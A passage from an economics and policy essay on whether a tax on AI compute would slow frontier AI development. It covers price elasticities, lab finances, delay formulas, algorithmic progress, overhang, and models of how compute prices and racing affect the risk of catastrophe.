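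A rent rise caused by scarcity also differs from a tax because the extra money goes to chip owners instead of the government. The owners can use that money to order more chips.

### Why fewer chips would come later

A levy that sellers absorb this year could still reduce the number of chips made in later years. Suppose that a chip from a new factory costs $18,000 to make, including a share of the cost of the building and machines. If the chip sells for $30,000, the factory makes $12,000 on each one and is a good investment. If the seller absorbs a $15,000 levy, it keeps only $15,000 and loses $3,000 on each chip, so nobody builds the factory. Existing factories keep running because their owners have already paid for the buildings and machines.

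Chipmakers are already cautious about building factories. Lichtenberg and Kumar (2026), in *The AI economy could crash on mounting chip costs*, write that a new factory may cost tens of billions of dollars and take several years to build, and that chipmakers fear they won't recover the cost if demand collapses. A levy would add to that fear, especially if companies expected the rate to rise. The effect would be weaker where most of the profit goes to the chip's designer. Nvidia pays other companies to make its chips, and if it earned $10,000 on each one after the levy, it would still want as many as it could get.

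Manufacturers could change what they produce sooner than they could open or close factories. Lichtenberg and Kumar note that AI chips often share production lines with other chips, and that manufacturers favour AI chips because they earn more from them. A levy would narrow that difference in earnings, so some lines might go back to making chips for cars and laptops. Memory production could shift in the same way. The research firm TrendForce expects memory to stay in short supply through 2027, partly because manufacturers are concentrating on the specialised kind that AI servers use, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*.

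Chips are also only one of the bottlenecks. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026), Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia lists electric power and grid connections as others. If a company has secured 100 megawatts and can't get more, it will probably buy enough chips to use all of that power whether or not there is a levy.

A levy on new chips might take years to work its way into cloud prices, because cloud companies would still be renting out chips they bought before it. The New Indian Express reports that the list price of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 rose from about $8,565 in March 2025 to $16,000 in 2026, yet the Indian cloud company CloudPe expected its own prices to rise by only 15 to 20 per cent because it had bought many of its chips early. In late 2025, the head of the French cloud company OVH similarly expected servers to cost 15 to 35 per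 cent more within a year, but some cloud products only 5 to 10 per cent more (Techzine, *OVH expects cloud prices to rise in 2026*). If the levy made new chips scarce enough to push rents up sooner, owners of old chips would collect higher rents without paying it. Google, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate has roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power, would gain the most.

### How customers respond to the price of AI

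Economists have begun to measure how much less AI people use when it costs more. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where app developers buy tokens from many providers. A simple comparison of prices and sales is misleading because better models cost more and still attract more users. When Demirer and colleagues ignored quality differences between models, they got an elasticity of 0.55.

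That estimate covered only open models, which any company with enough chips can host, so several hosts often sell the same model at different prices. Demirer and colleagues therefore also compared prices within each model. Quality is then largely the same, so a host's sales after a price change show how customers respond to price. This gave an elasticity of 1.08, or 1.11 after they also allowed for lasting differences between hosts. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, the newsletter writer whoisnnamdi also estimated an elasticity of almost exactly 1 from OpenRouter data.

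If the elasticity were about 1, a tax would be fairly effective at reducing AI use. But these estimates are for individual sellers, and a customer whose host raises its price can buy the same model from another host. If a tax raised every host's price, the customer could only pay more or use less. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the elasticity of the whole market to be substantially smaller. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the measured response doesn't come from customers' decisions. However, the response over several years could be larger than the day-to-day response, because companies take time to decide how much AI to use.

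*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens bought through OpenRouter, found that a 10 per cent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, which would be an elasticity of about 0.06. However, the study compares different models, so differences in quality can distort the estimate, a problem that Demirer and colleagues worked to remove. The averages also hide large differences between users. Companies with critical tasks paid high prices, while many hobbyists chose cheap models.

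Other evidence points to more elastic demand. Flight reports that the average price of tokens fell 40 per cent between the end of June and mid-August 2026. In July, AI spending per employee rose 49 per cent among the 1 per cent of firms that spend most on AI, and 9 per cent at the median firm. If cheaper tokens caused the increase, the elasticity is above 1 even for the median firm, because spending rises after a price cut only if the quantity bought grows by more than the price falls. But AI spending had already been rising for years, and part of it goes on subscriptions and rented chips. One month of data isn't enough to separate the effect of the price cut from that growth, and Flight calls the evidence tentative. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a paper about putting cryptocurrency miners' computing to better use, also predicts that demand for inference will be elastic,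 because lower prices make new uses worthwhile, but it doesn't estimate the elasticity.

Token buyers' responses to price are also a poor guide to how labs would respond to a compute tax. Buyers decide how many tokens to use, but whether a tax slows development depends on how much compute labs use for research, which none of these studies measures.

### What research compute is worth to a lab

Anthropic's accounts give some idea of how much revenue a lab will give up to do research. In the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, it spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve customers and earned $16.3 billion from them, or nearly $7 for each dollar of compute. Over the same six months it spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and its own use of its AI model, Claude, even though it had more customer demand than it could meet. If the customers it turned away would have paid as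 much per dollar of compute as those it served, each dollar of compute spent on research cost Anthropic nearly $7 in lost sales. A 100 per cent tax on research compute would add $1 to that, or about 15 per cent.

This overstates the cost, because the customers Anthropic turned away were probably worth less than those it served, and because it needs research to have anything to sell next year. Still, a modest tax would probably do little to change the plans of a lab that already forgoes that much revenue to do research.

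Labs have also committed in advance to pay for years of compute. Tom's Hardware counts deals worth about $800 billion, and Anthropic can't cancel most of them. It owes Google and Amazon a minimum whether it uses the chips or not, so using another chip-hour costs it almost nothing extra. A tax on chip-hours would therefore leave those chips idle only if an hour of use were worth less than the tax. The largest exception is a deal with SpaceXAI for about $3.1 billion a month, which Anthropic can cancel at 90 days' notice from early 2027. A tax would affect Anthropic's future orders much more than its use of compute it has already ordered.

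The forum post *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that if compute is limited, it goes to whoever can earn the most from it, and a company like OpenAI can outbid almost everybody. A levy on all chips might therefore cut total compute quite a lot while increasing the leading labs' share of it. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) assumes the same pattern among token buyers, with independent developers very sensitive to price, consumer chat services less so, and businesses that build AI into their core products hardly at all. This fits the behaviour in the OpenRouter study. An average elasticity of 0.5 could mean 0.8 for universities and start-ups and 0.2 for frontier labs.

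### What a delay is worth

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a new 100-megawatt data centre, covering its costs, taxes and revenue over twelve years. They valued a US facility at roughly $10 billion, then changed one factor at a time.

| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | $877 million |
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
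| Losing state tax breaks | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers | $172 million |
| 5% tariff on servers | $43 million |

The 20 per cent tariff costs about a third as much as a one-year delay, so companies have a strong reason to pay it and open on time. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that a company with power for its chips is "going to get demand, whatever the power costs".

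That tariff is far smaller than a tax meant to slow frontier development. It applies only to servers assembled in Taiwan, and the model assumes 60 per cent pass-through, so buyers pay 12 per cent more. The 5 per cent tariff costs exactly a quarter as much, which suggests that the loss grows in proportion to the rate. If that held at higher rates, a 100 per cent levy with full pass-through would cost about $1.4 billion, far more than opening 18 months late. But that is only about a seventh of the facility's value, so the data centre would probably still be worth building. These results depend on AI companies continuing to pay something like 2026 prices for compute. If revenue fell, the same levy could stop a barely profitable project.

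The calculation concerns one data centre, and a company deciding how many to build also has to find the money.

### The limit on what labs can spend

The best reply to the objection is that a lab may want more compute than it can afford. Suppose a lab raises $10 billion and spends it all on compute. At $2 a chip-hour it buys 5 billion hours, and at $4 it buys 2.5 billion. Doubling the price halves the quantity, so the elasticity is exactly 1, no matter how much more the lab wants.

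In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent 201 per cent of its revenue on compute (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026) and relied on investors to cover the difference. A year later, it spent only 55 per cent of its revenue on compute.

Anthropic has plenty of cash despite reporting an $80.7 billion loss for the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Most of the loss, $72.4 billion, was an accounting charge. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that the charge arose mostly because a rise in Anthropic's value made the loans that investors can swap for shares more valuable. The operating loss was $693 million, and the company made its first operating profit in the second quarter.

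A 100 per cent tax on all of Anthropic's compute in those six months would have cost it about $9 billion. Its cash would have covered payments of that size every six months for about seven years without cutting research. In mid-2026 a tax could therefore have taken a lot of Anthropic's money without reducing its compute, and the price elasticity of its demand for compute was probably well below 1.

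That will change as payments under the contracts begin. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year, more than twice its annualized revenue in mid-2026. If suppliers passed on a 100 per cent tax, it would add another $103 billion a year, which $131 billion would cover for about 15 months. After that, Anthropic would have to earn more, raise more or order less. Its share sale could raise up to $100 billion, enough to pay the tax for about another year.

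A lab's budget isn't fixed either. Investors put in less when they expect lower returns, and a tax lowers those returns. If a doubling of the price led them to give a lab a fifth less, it could buy only 40 per cent as much compute, and its elasticity of demand would be about 1.3. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026), investors were already nervous by the time of the filing, and some had cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week. But the same report describes Meta trying to raise up to $95 billion and SpaceX leasing chips in a $40 billion deal, so large sums were still available.

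Labs could try to pass the tax on to customers, but Bloomberg Opinion (2026) gives reasons to doubt that they could pass on all of it. Compute was getting more expensive while the price of tokens fell, and the share of surveyed businesses' tokens that came from freely downloadable models had grown from 23 per cent to more than a third. A lab that raised its prices by much would lose some customers to those models, although they also run on chips and would cost more under a general tax. Anthropic has room to absorb a tax on the compute it uses to serve customers. After paying for that compute, it kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, and it would have kept about 71 cents if the compute had cost twice as much.

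The budget limit is much weaker for labs that belong to large technology companies. Google can pay for its AI research out of profits from other businesses, and the biggest US technology companies together planned to spend about $670 billion on computing in 2026. A tax high enough to make Anthropic or OpenAI cut back might leave Google DeepMind's research almost unchanged. The tax would still slow those two, but it would also give Google a larger lead.

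### Moving abroad and buying less

Critics of a compute tax make two claims that seem to contradict each other. Some, like Albrecht, say the tax base is too elastic to raise much money, because a US tax would push training runs to Canada or the Gulf states. Others say demand for compute is too inelastic for a tax to slow frontier development.

Albrecht is right about the elasticity of the US tax base, and the other critics are right about the elasticity of the labs' total compute. Suppose American labs use 100 units of compute at home and a US tax doubles the price. The labs move 60 units to Canada, where there is no tax, and give up 5 units altogether. The US tax base falls from 100 units to 35, an elasticity of 1.5, while the labs' total compute falls from 100 units to 95, an elasticity of 0.07.

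A government loses tax revenue both when compute moves abroad and when nobody buys it, but only the 5 units that nobody bought slow AI development. Relabelling has the same effect as moving abroad, because a lab that reports 60 units of research as customer service pays less tax and does just as much research.

If every country with large data centres charged the same tax, the labs would have nowhere to move the 60 units, and the two criticisms could not both be right. Labs would either buy much less compute and slow down, or keep buying it and pay governments a great deal of money.

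## How many months of delay would a given tax buy?

A one-off cut in a lab's compute delays the lab only until growth makes up the loss. On this reasoning, a commenter in *Updating my AI timelines*, a thread from soon after ChatGPT's release, expected a tax on AI chips to delay progress by only months. Effective compute (physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) was doubling more than once a year, so a worldwide 100 per cent tax would set it back by less than a year. Another commenter added that the tax would shift the growth curve to the right without making it less steep.

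### From a price rise to a delay

Suppose a lab's compute grows by the same factor every year, and a tax raises the price of compute once and then stays at the same rate. If the elasticity is constant, the lab has a fixed fraction of the compute it would otherwise have had, this year and every later year. The delay is the time that growth takes to make up the difference:

delay in years = elasticity × ln(price factor) ÷ ln(annual growth factor of effective compute)

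The price factor is the new price divided by the old one, and ln is the natural logarithm. With an elasticity of 1 and compute tripling every year, doubling the price causes a delay of ln 2 ÷ ln 3 = 0.63 years, or 7.6 months. If better algorithms also triple the work each unit of compute can do each year, effective compute grows ninefold a year and the delay falls to 3.8 months. A tenfold price increase causes a delay of 2.1 years without the better algorithms and 1.05 years with them.

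The tax delays every milestone by the same amount. Ignoring algorithmic progress, a lab on course to have 100 times today's compute in 4.2 years would take 4.8 years under the tax, and a lab on course to have 10,000 times today's compute in 8.4 years would take 9.

The delay grows with the logarithm of the price, so each further doubling adds 7.6 months. A fourfold price gives 15 months of delay and an eightfold price gives 23. A reader in the same thread thought there was a more than 10 per cent chance that governments would cut the largest developers' effective compute by more than 99 per cent. Even a one-off cut of 99 per cent would undo only 4.2 years of threefold annual growth, or 2.1 years of ninefold annual growth.

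A levy on new chips would take time to have its full effect, because labs would keep their existing chips. If the stock of chips triples every year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old. A levy that halved purchases would leave the stock at 67 per cent of its untaxed level after one year and 56 per cent after two. Labs would be 4.4 months behind after the first year and 6.4 months behind after the second, and the delay would eventually approach 7.6 months.

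The formula assumes that the elasticity is the same at every price and in every year, and that algorithms improve at the same pace however much compute a lab has. The second assumption is probably wrong, and correcting it makes the estimated delay longer.

### Current growth rates

The growth rate to use depends on whose compute the tax is meant to slow. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, and the compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020. OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. The table assumes an elasticity of 1.

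| Measure of compute | Yearly growth | Price doubles: compute alone | Price doubles: algorithms also triple | Tenfold price: compute alone | Tenfold price: algorithms also triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold worldwide | 2.5× | 9.1 months | 4.1 months | 30 months | 14 months |
| OpenAI's total compute | 4× | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 20 months | 11 months |
| Frontier training runs | 5× | 5.2 months | 3.1 months | 17 months | 10 months |

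OpenAI's fourfold growth is probably the best guide for a tax on frontier labs. The labs' spending on compute was still growing at roughly that pace, by four times a year at Anthropic and three times at OpenAI, according to a November item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The size of training runs is a worse guide, because labs have found ways to improve models without making the runs much larger. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from December 2026, reports figures from Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Kaplan also compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning,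 a later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

The figures in the table are for a doubling of the price of compute. A 100 per cent levy on hardware alone would raise the price by about 62 to 80 per cent. At OpenAI's growth rate, with algorithmic efficiency tripling, that would cause a delay of 2.3 to 2.8 months, or less than one month if the elasticity is 0.3.

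### How fast do algorithms improve?

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is much less certain than that of chips. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates which imply that the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months, a gain of about three to four times a year. One is a guess by Dario Amodei. Another is from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which estimated a gain of about three times a year by removing the effect of cheaper hardware from the falling cost of running models.

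Other estimates are much further apart. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain at only 1.6 times a year, but it holds training data and model size fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts it at several times a year, possibly ten or more, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. Much of the gain may come from better data, which a tax on chips would not directly affect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure. It tracks the compute a model needs to match a level others have already reached, so it is more informative about followers than about the leading labs.

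With compute growing fourfold and an elasticity of 1, these estimates give the following delays.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Price doubles | Tenfold price |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (Gundlach) | 4.5 months | 15 months |
| 3× (*The Price of Progress*) | 3.3 months | 11 months |
| 10× (Epoch AI's upper range) | 2.3 months | 7.5 months |
| 60× (MIRI) | 1.5 months | 5 months |

The estimates of the yearly gain differ by a factor of almost 40, but the delays differ by a factor of only three. Doubling the price would therefore cause a delay of months, as the forum commenter said, whichever estimate is right.

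Progress has also sped up. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks in 2026 investigating Anthropic's internal research. Its November report, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. A lab progressing 1.9 times as fast would also make up lost ground 1.9 times as fast, so the 3.3 months would shrink to about 1.8.

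### A tax that rises every year

To make the curve less steep, the tax has to keep raising the price. If the price factor is multiplied by the same number, r, every year, then

new annual growth factor = old annual growth factor ÷ r^elasticity

Cutting the growth of compute from threefold to twofold a year requires an r of 1.5 if the elasticity is 1, and 2.25 if it is 0.5. The table applies these values to a chip-hour that costs $2 before tax.

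| Year | Price factor, elasticity 1 | Tax per chip-hour | Price factor, elasticity 0.5 | Tax per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | $1.00 | 2.25 | $2.50 |
| 2 | 2.25 | $2.50 | 5.1 | $8.13 |
| 3 | 3.4 | $4.75 | 11.4 | $20.78 |
| 4 | 5.1 | $8.13 | 25.6 | $49.26 |

After four years the lab would have 16 times its original compute instead of 81 times, and would be a year and a half behind. It would take 6.3 years to reach 81 times, a delay of 2.3 years, and the delay would keep growing as long as the tax kept rising. But if the tax didn't slow algorithmic progress, and efficiency kept tripling every year, effective compute would still grow sixfold a year, compared with ninefold without the tax.

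Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. At an elasticity of 1, the price factor grows 1.5-fold each year, which roughly cancels that gain. The price of compute, tax included, then stays about level, so labs can get more compute only by spending more.

A government could achieve part of this without raising the rate, by charging a fixed sum per unit of computing. Suppose a unit costs 10 cents and the tax is 10 cents, so the price doubles. If chips keep improving by 49 per cent a year, the same unit will cost about 2 cents before tax after four years. With the tax still at 10 cents, buyers will pay nearly six times the untaxed price. At an elasticity of 1, that would cut annual growth from threefold to an average of about 2.3-fold over the four years, whereas a constant percentage tax would leave it at threefold.

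This depends on compute getting cheaper, which did not happen during the 2026 shortage. A $2 tax doubles the price of a $2 chip-hour, but it adds only 77 per cent if scarcity raises the untaxed price to $2.60.

### Algorithms that need compute

Labs find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If a tax makes experiments scarcer, algorithms should improve more slowly too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take this to its limit and treat experiment compute as the only thing that drives algorithmic progress. Their equation is

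yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is how efficient algorithms are, E is experiment compute, λ is how strongly extra experiments speed up progress, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. After a transition of some months, algorithms grow in proportion to the growth of experiment compute.

In that case, a lab whose compute is 7.6 months behind also has algorithms 7.6 months behind. The delay from a doubled price is therefore 7.6 months instead of 3.8, no matter how fast algorithms improve. If only half of algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute, the delay is 5.7 months. A rising tax would cause a longer delay. If all algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute, a tax that cut the yearly growth of compute from threefold to twofold would do the same to algorithms, and effective compute would grow fourfold a year instead of ninefold.

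Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They forecast AI's time horizon, which is the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. On the old trend, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029, but with the slowdown it would do so in 2033. At 80 per cent reliability, the slowdown delays month-long tasks by seven years. A shortage of money causes this slowdown, but in the model a tax that slowed compute growth by the same amount would cause the same delay.

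Whitfill and colleagues' evidence supports only part of their model. They compared different sizes of model within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms are the same and only the compute differs. Time horizon rose with training compute in close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, and a single slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation within each family. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but it doesn't test whether experiments drive algorithmic progress, an assumption they call contestable. That assumption also rules out a future in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. In that future, a compute tax would delay progress very little unless it was high enough to make labs run fewer AI researchers.

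Other research gives some support to the link. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that two changes could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023: the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both are worth more in larger training runs, so a lab with less compute would gain less even from ideas it already had. This evidence is partly an extrapolation to larger scales than the researchers tested. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that the most important advances tend to need a lot of compute to pay off, though it could not explain why.

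Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found evidence against a tight link between compute and algorithmic progress. He catalogued 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute needed to develop each one. Half would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips, or with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But that half may account for much less than half of the gains. If the most valuable ideas need large experiments, his result is compatible with a tight link. He also found that the compute needed for the more demanding innovations doubled every year.

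In the newest evidence, from an investigation inside Anthropic, METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute had not caused the company's acceleration. It also saw no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months. Both findings count against the assumption that algorithmic progress closely follows compute. But the evidence is weaker than it sounds, because METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation and Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from the public version. In July, METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) had listed experiments among the possible bottlenecks and found that the evidence for all of them was not overwhelming.

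METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. A compute tax that covered a lab's internal use would make AI assistants more expensive, since they run on chips. But according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average. If those ratings, which come partly from informal polls, are even roughly right, Anthropic would pay a very high tax before giving up the assistants.

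### What labs could do to catch up

A lab that has to cut its compute can choose which uses to cut. Suppose a lab has 100 units, split evenly between research and customers as OpenAI's were in 2025. A tax on all compute doubles the price, and at an elasticity of 1 the lab keeps 50 units. If it gives 40 of them to research, its research compute falls by only a fifth, and at threefold growth the delay is 2.4 months, instead of 7.6 if it cut both uses equally. But customers would get 10 units, down from 50, and the lab would lose most of the income that pays for its chips. A tax on research compute alone would instead encourage the lab to shift compute from research to customers.

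Labs can also outbid other buyers for chips, but only for a limited time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadrupled every year while the world total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent in five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world total, so the same tax would delay them longer. With their compute only doubling each year, a tax that doubled its price would delay them by 4.6 months if algorithmic efficiency still tripled annually, and by a full year if algorithmic progress depended entirely on compute.

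Labs can also shorten the delay by using their chips better. The formula already includes the usual improvement in hardware, so only extra improvement caused by the tax counts. A lab that raised its utilisation from 25 to 35 per cent would get a one-time gain of 40 per cent more computing from each chip, enough to cancel almost half of the 7.6 months.

The delay would shrink further if labs became willing to pay more for compute. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. A lab growing that fast may respond much less to price. If its elasticity fell from 1 to 0.3 during the tax and the rate stayed the same, the delay would fall from 7.6 months to 2.3. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof points out this weakness and suggests tax rates that the government can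 adjust as it learns more.

### What happens when the tax ends

If a government repealed a tax that had doubled the price of compute, the price factor would return to 1 and the delay in the formula would return to zero. Over the next year, a lab could regain the lost half of its compute on top of its usual growth, and so grow its compute sixfold instead of threefold. If the repeal came after four years of the rising tax, a lab could increase its compute 15-fold in a year, assuming an elasticity of 1. People in the field call this stored-up potential an overhang.

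felipecalerof explains it with a six-month pause on large training runs. During the pause chips get better and researchers find better algorithms, so when it ends the same money trains a much more capable model. Progress is then faster than it would have been without the pause, and wins back part of the lost time. If the pause ends before AI reaches the capabilities that people most fear, it may add nothing to the time they have to prepare once those capabilities are close. A large overhang also makes a slowdown harder to enforce, because more companies can afford to reach the forbidden level and each has more to gain by cheating.

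A tax should leave a smaller overhang than a pause of the same length, because taxed labs can use new algorithms as soon as they find them and buy more chips whenever they are worth the price. felipecalerof compares this to a release valve, with the drawback that the tax slows development less over time.

One reply to the overhang argument applies to any slowdown lasting several years. Chipmakers improve their products partly by making a lot of them, so chips would improve more slowly if labs bought fewer. felipecalerof makes this point about a five-year limit on research compute, and expects the effect to be negligible over six months. After a long tax on all chips, catching up could also take years, because labs would have to wait for chips to be made and data centres to be built. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

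A tax on research compute alone would leave more of an overhang, because the chips would still exist. A lab that had moved half of its research chips to serving customers could move them back soon after the tax was repealed and double its research compute without buying more chips.

No government has yet taxed or paused frontier AI and then stopped, so the overhang argument and the reply to it are both based on how the industry works. felipecalerof says it is hard to be confident in either, because the answer depends on how chip demand responds to price and how much cloud companies have already committed to spend. A government could reduce the risk by phasing the tax out. If it lowered a doubled price back to normal by the same percentage each year for three years, a lab's compute would grow about 3.8-fold in each of those years, instead of sixfold in the first year if the tax ended all at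 once.

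## Would slower mean safer?

A delay of a few months makes AI safer only if safety work gains ground on capabilities in the meantime. A 2023 economics paper includes a price for compute and models how developers would respond if it rose. Four more economics papers, from autumn 2026, model what extra time is worth and why labs don't take it, but include no compute price or tax.

### How developers respond to a higher price

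Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, describe developers who compete for a single prize. Each buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. If X_p is the compute for performance and X_s the compute for safety, then

performance = B × X_p^β

safety = A × X_s^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety is the odds against a developer causing a disaster, so a value of 19 means odds of 19 to 1, or a 5 per cent chance of disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how much extra compute helps. θ measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as it becomes more capable. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. If any developer causes a disaster, nobody wins and all of them suffer a loss.

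Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, a higher price for compute makes disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α ÷ β. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and a tax makes every developer halve both uses of compute. The cut in safety work lowers the odds of a safe outcome by 29 per cent, but each developer also builds a weaker system, which is easier to make safe. If θ is 2, the weaker system doubles the odds, leaving them 41 per cent higher than before the tax. If θ is 0.5, the weaker system raises the odds by only 19 per cent, leaving them 16 per cent lower than before the tax.

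In practice, developers would not cut both uses equally, because each weighs safety against its chance of winning. The table shows the solution to the equations for two identical developers when the price of compute doubles. Each starts with a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and each would lose as much in a disaster as the prize is worth.

| | Safety gets harder quickly (θ = 2) | Safety gets harder slowly (θ = 0.5) |
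|---|---|---|
| Compute for performance | Down 41% | Down 52% |
| Compute for safety | Down 55% | Down 45% |
| Chance of disaster before | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Chance of disaster after | 8.7% | 10.9% |

When θ is 2, developers cut safety work more than performance work, but disaster still becomes less likely because they build less capable systems.

One sentence in the paper's introduction reverses the condition. The equations, abstract and conclusion match the table, as does Jensen's blog summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, which gives the condition for a price cut: cheaper compute improves safety only if extra spending on everything helps safety more than it helps performance.

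Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as the models grew, which would support making compute cheaper. But that research tested chatbots from 2022, and keeping control of a system smarter than its developers may be a much harder problem. Most people who want to slow AI already expect safety to get harder quickly, and whether Jensen and colleagues' model favors or opposes a tax depends on whether you share that premise. They also checked their claims by solving the model at many parameter values instead of proving them.

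### When the tax misses one lab

A tax may not raise every lab's costs equally. A percentage levy favours labs that design their own chips, such as Google, which also has the profits to pay a tax. Compared with a tax that every lab paid in full, such a levy would in effect give Google a discount.

Jensen and colleagues find that a discount for one developer can make disaster more or less likely, depending on the size of the discount. Unless θ is low, a small discount lowers safety, because the favoured developer builds more capable systems and its rival cuts corners to keep up. With a large enough discount, the rival can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can spend heavily on safety and the chance of disaster approaches zero. This last result depends on the prize being fixed. A lab that wanted powerful AI sooner for its own sake might spend part of the discount on speed.

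Which developer gets the discount also matters. When safety gets harder fairly quickly, it is usually better to give the discount to the more productive developer, because helping the laggard narrows the gap and makes both race harder. If θ is very high, the best choice is no discount at all. Even favouring the more careful lab can backfire, because its less careful rival cuts corners to catch up. If the rival got the discount instead, the careful lab would give up less safety than the rival does.

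Jensen concludes in the blog summary that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety. Taxes or discounts that depend on what a developer does, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, are probably much better.

### What a month is worth

Developers in that model choose their spending only once, so it covers how much compute they use but leaves out time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance that humans lose control of AI. Gan takes both numbers from the AI Futures Project and treats them as a scenario, not as estimates. Compute doubles every six months whatever happens, so the model has no room for a tax,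 but its account of delay applies to delay from any cause:

value of a month's wait = knowledge gained × danger still ahead − danger of the current model during that month

In this model, danger is a hazard that adds up over time. A total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 per cent probability corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. A month of safety research adds 0.086 units of knowledge, which reduces all later hazard by 8.3 per cent. Waiting a month at the start of the period is therefore worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. Waiting 12 months cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent.

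That 40 per cent is an input to the model. The AI Futures Project guessed it for a system in which outside assessors cap each company's risk, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would match that figure. If safety research produced nothing, waiting would only prolong exposure to a dangerous AI model. Gan says nobody has measured this productivity, so the model can show how the value of delay depends on it but cannot show that delay works.

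### Why labs don't slow down on their own

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a similar model with three labs. The first to finish is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. In the model, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they chose one pace together, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to 6 per cent.

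The labs race partly because each counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates, but mostly because each hopes to win the prize. Acting together, the labs would accept a month's delay if it cut total hazard by 0.0025. A racing lab would require a cut of 0.083, and the hope of beating its rivals accounts for 0.075 of that. These proportions depend on the scenario. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, a racing lab would require a cut of only 0.017.

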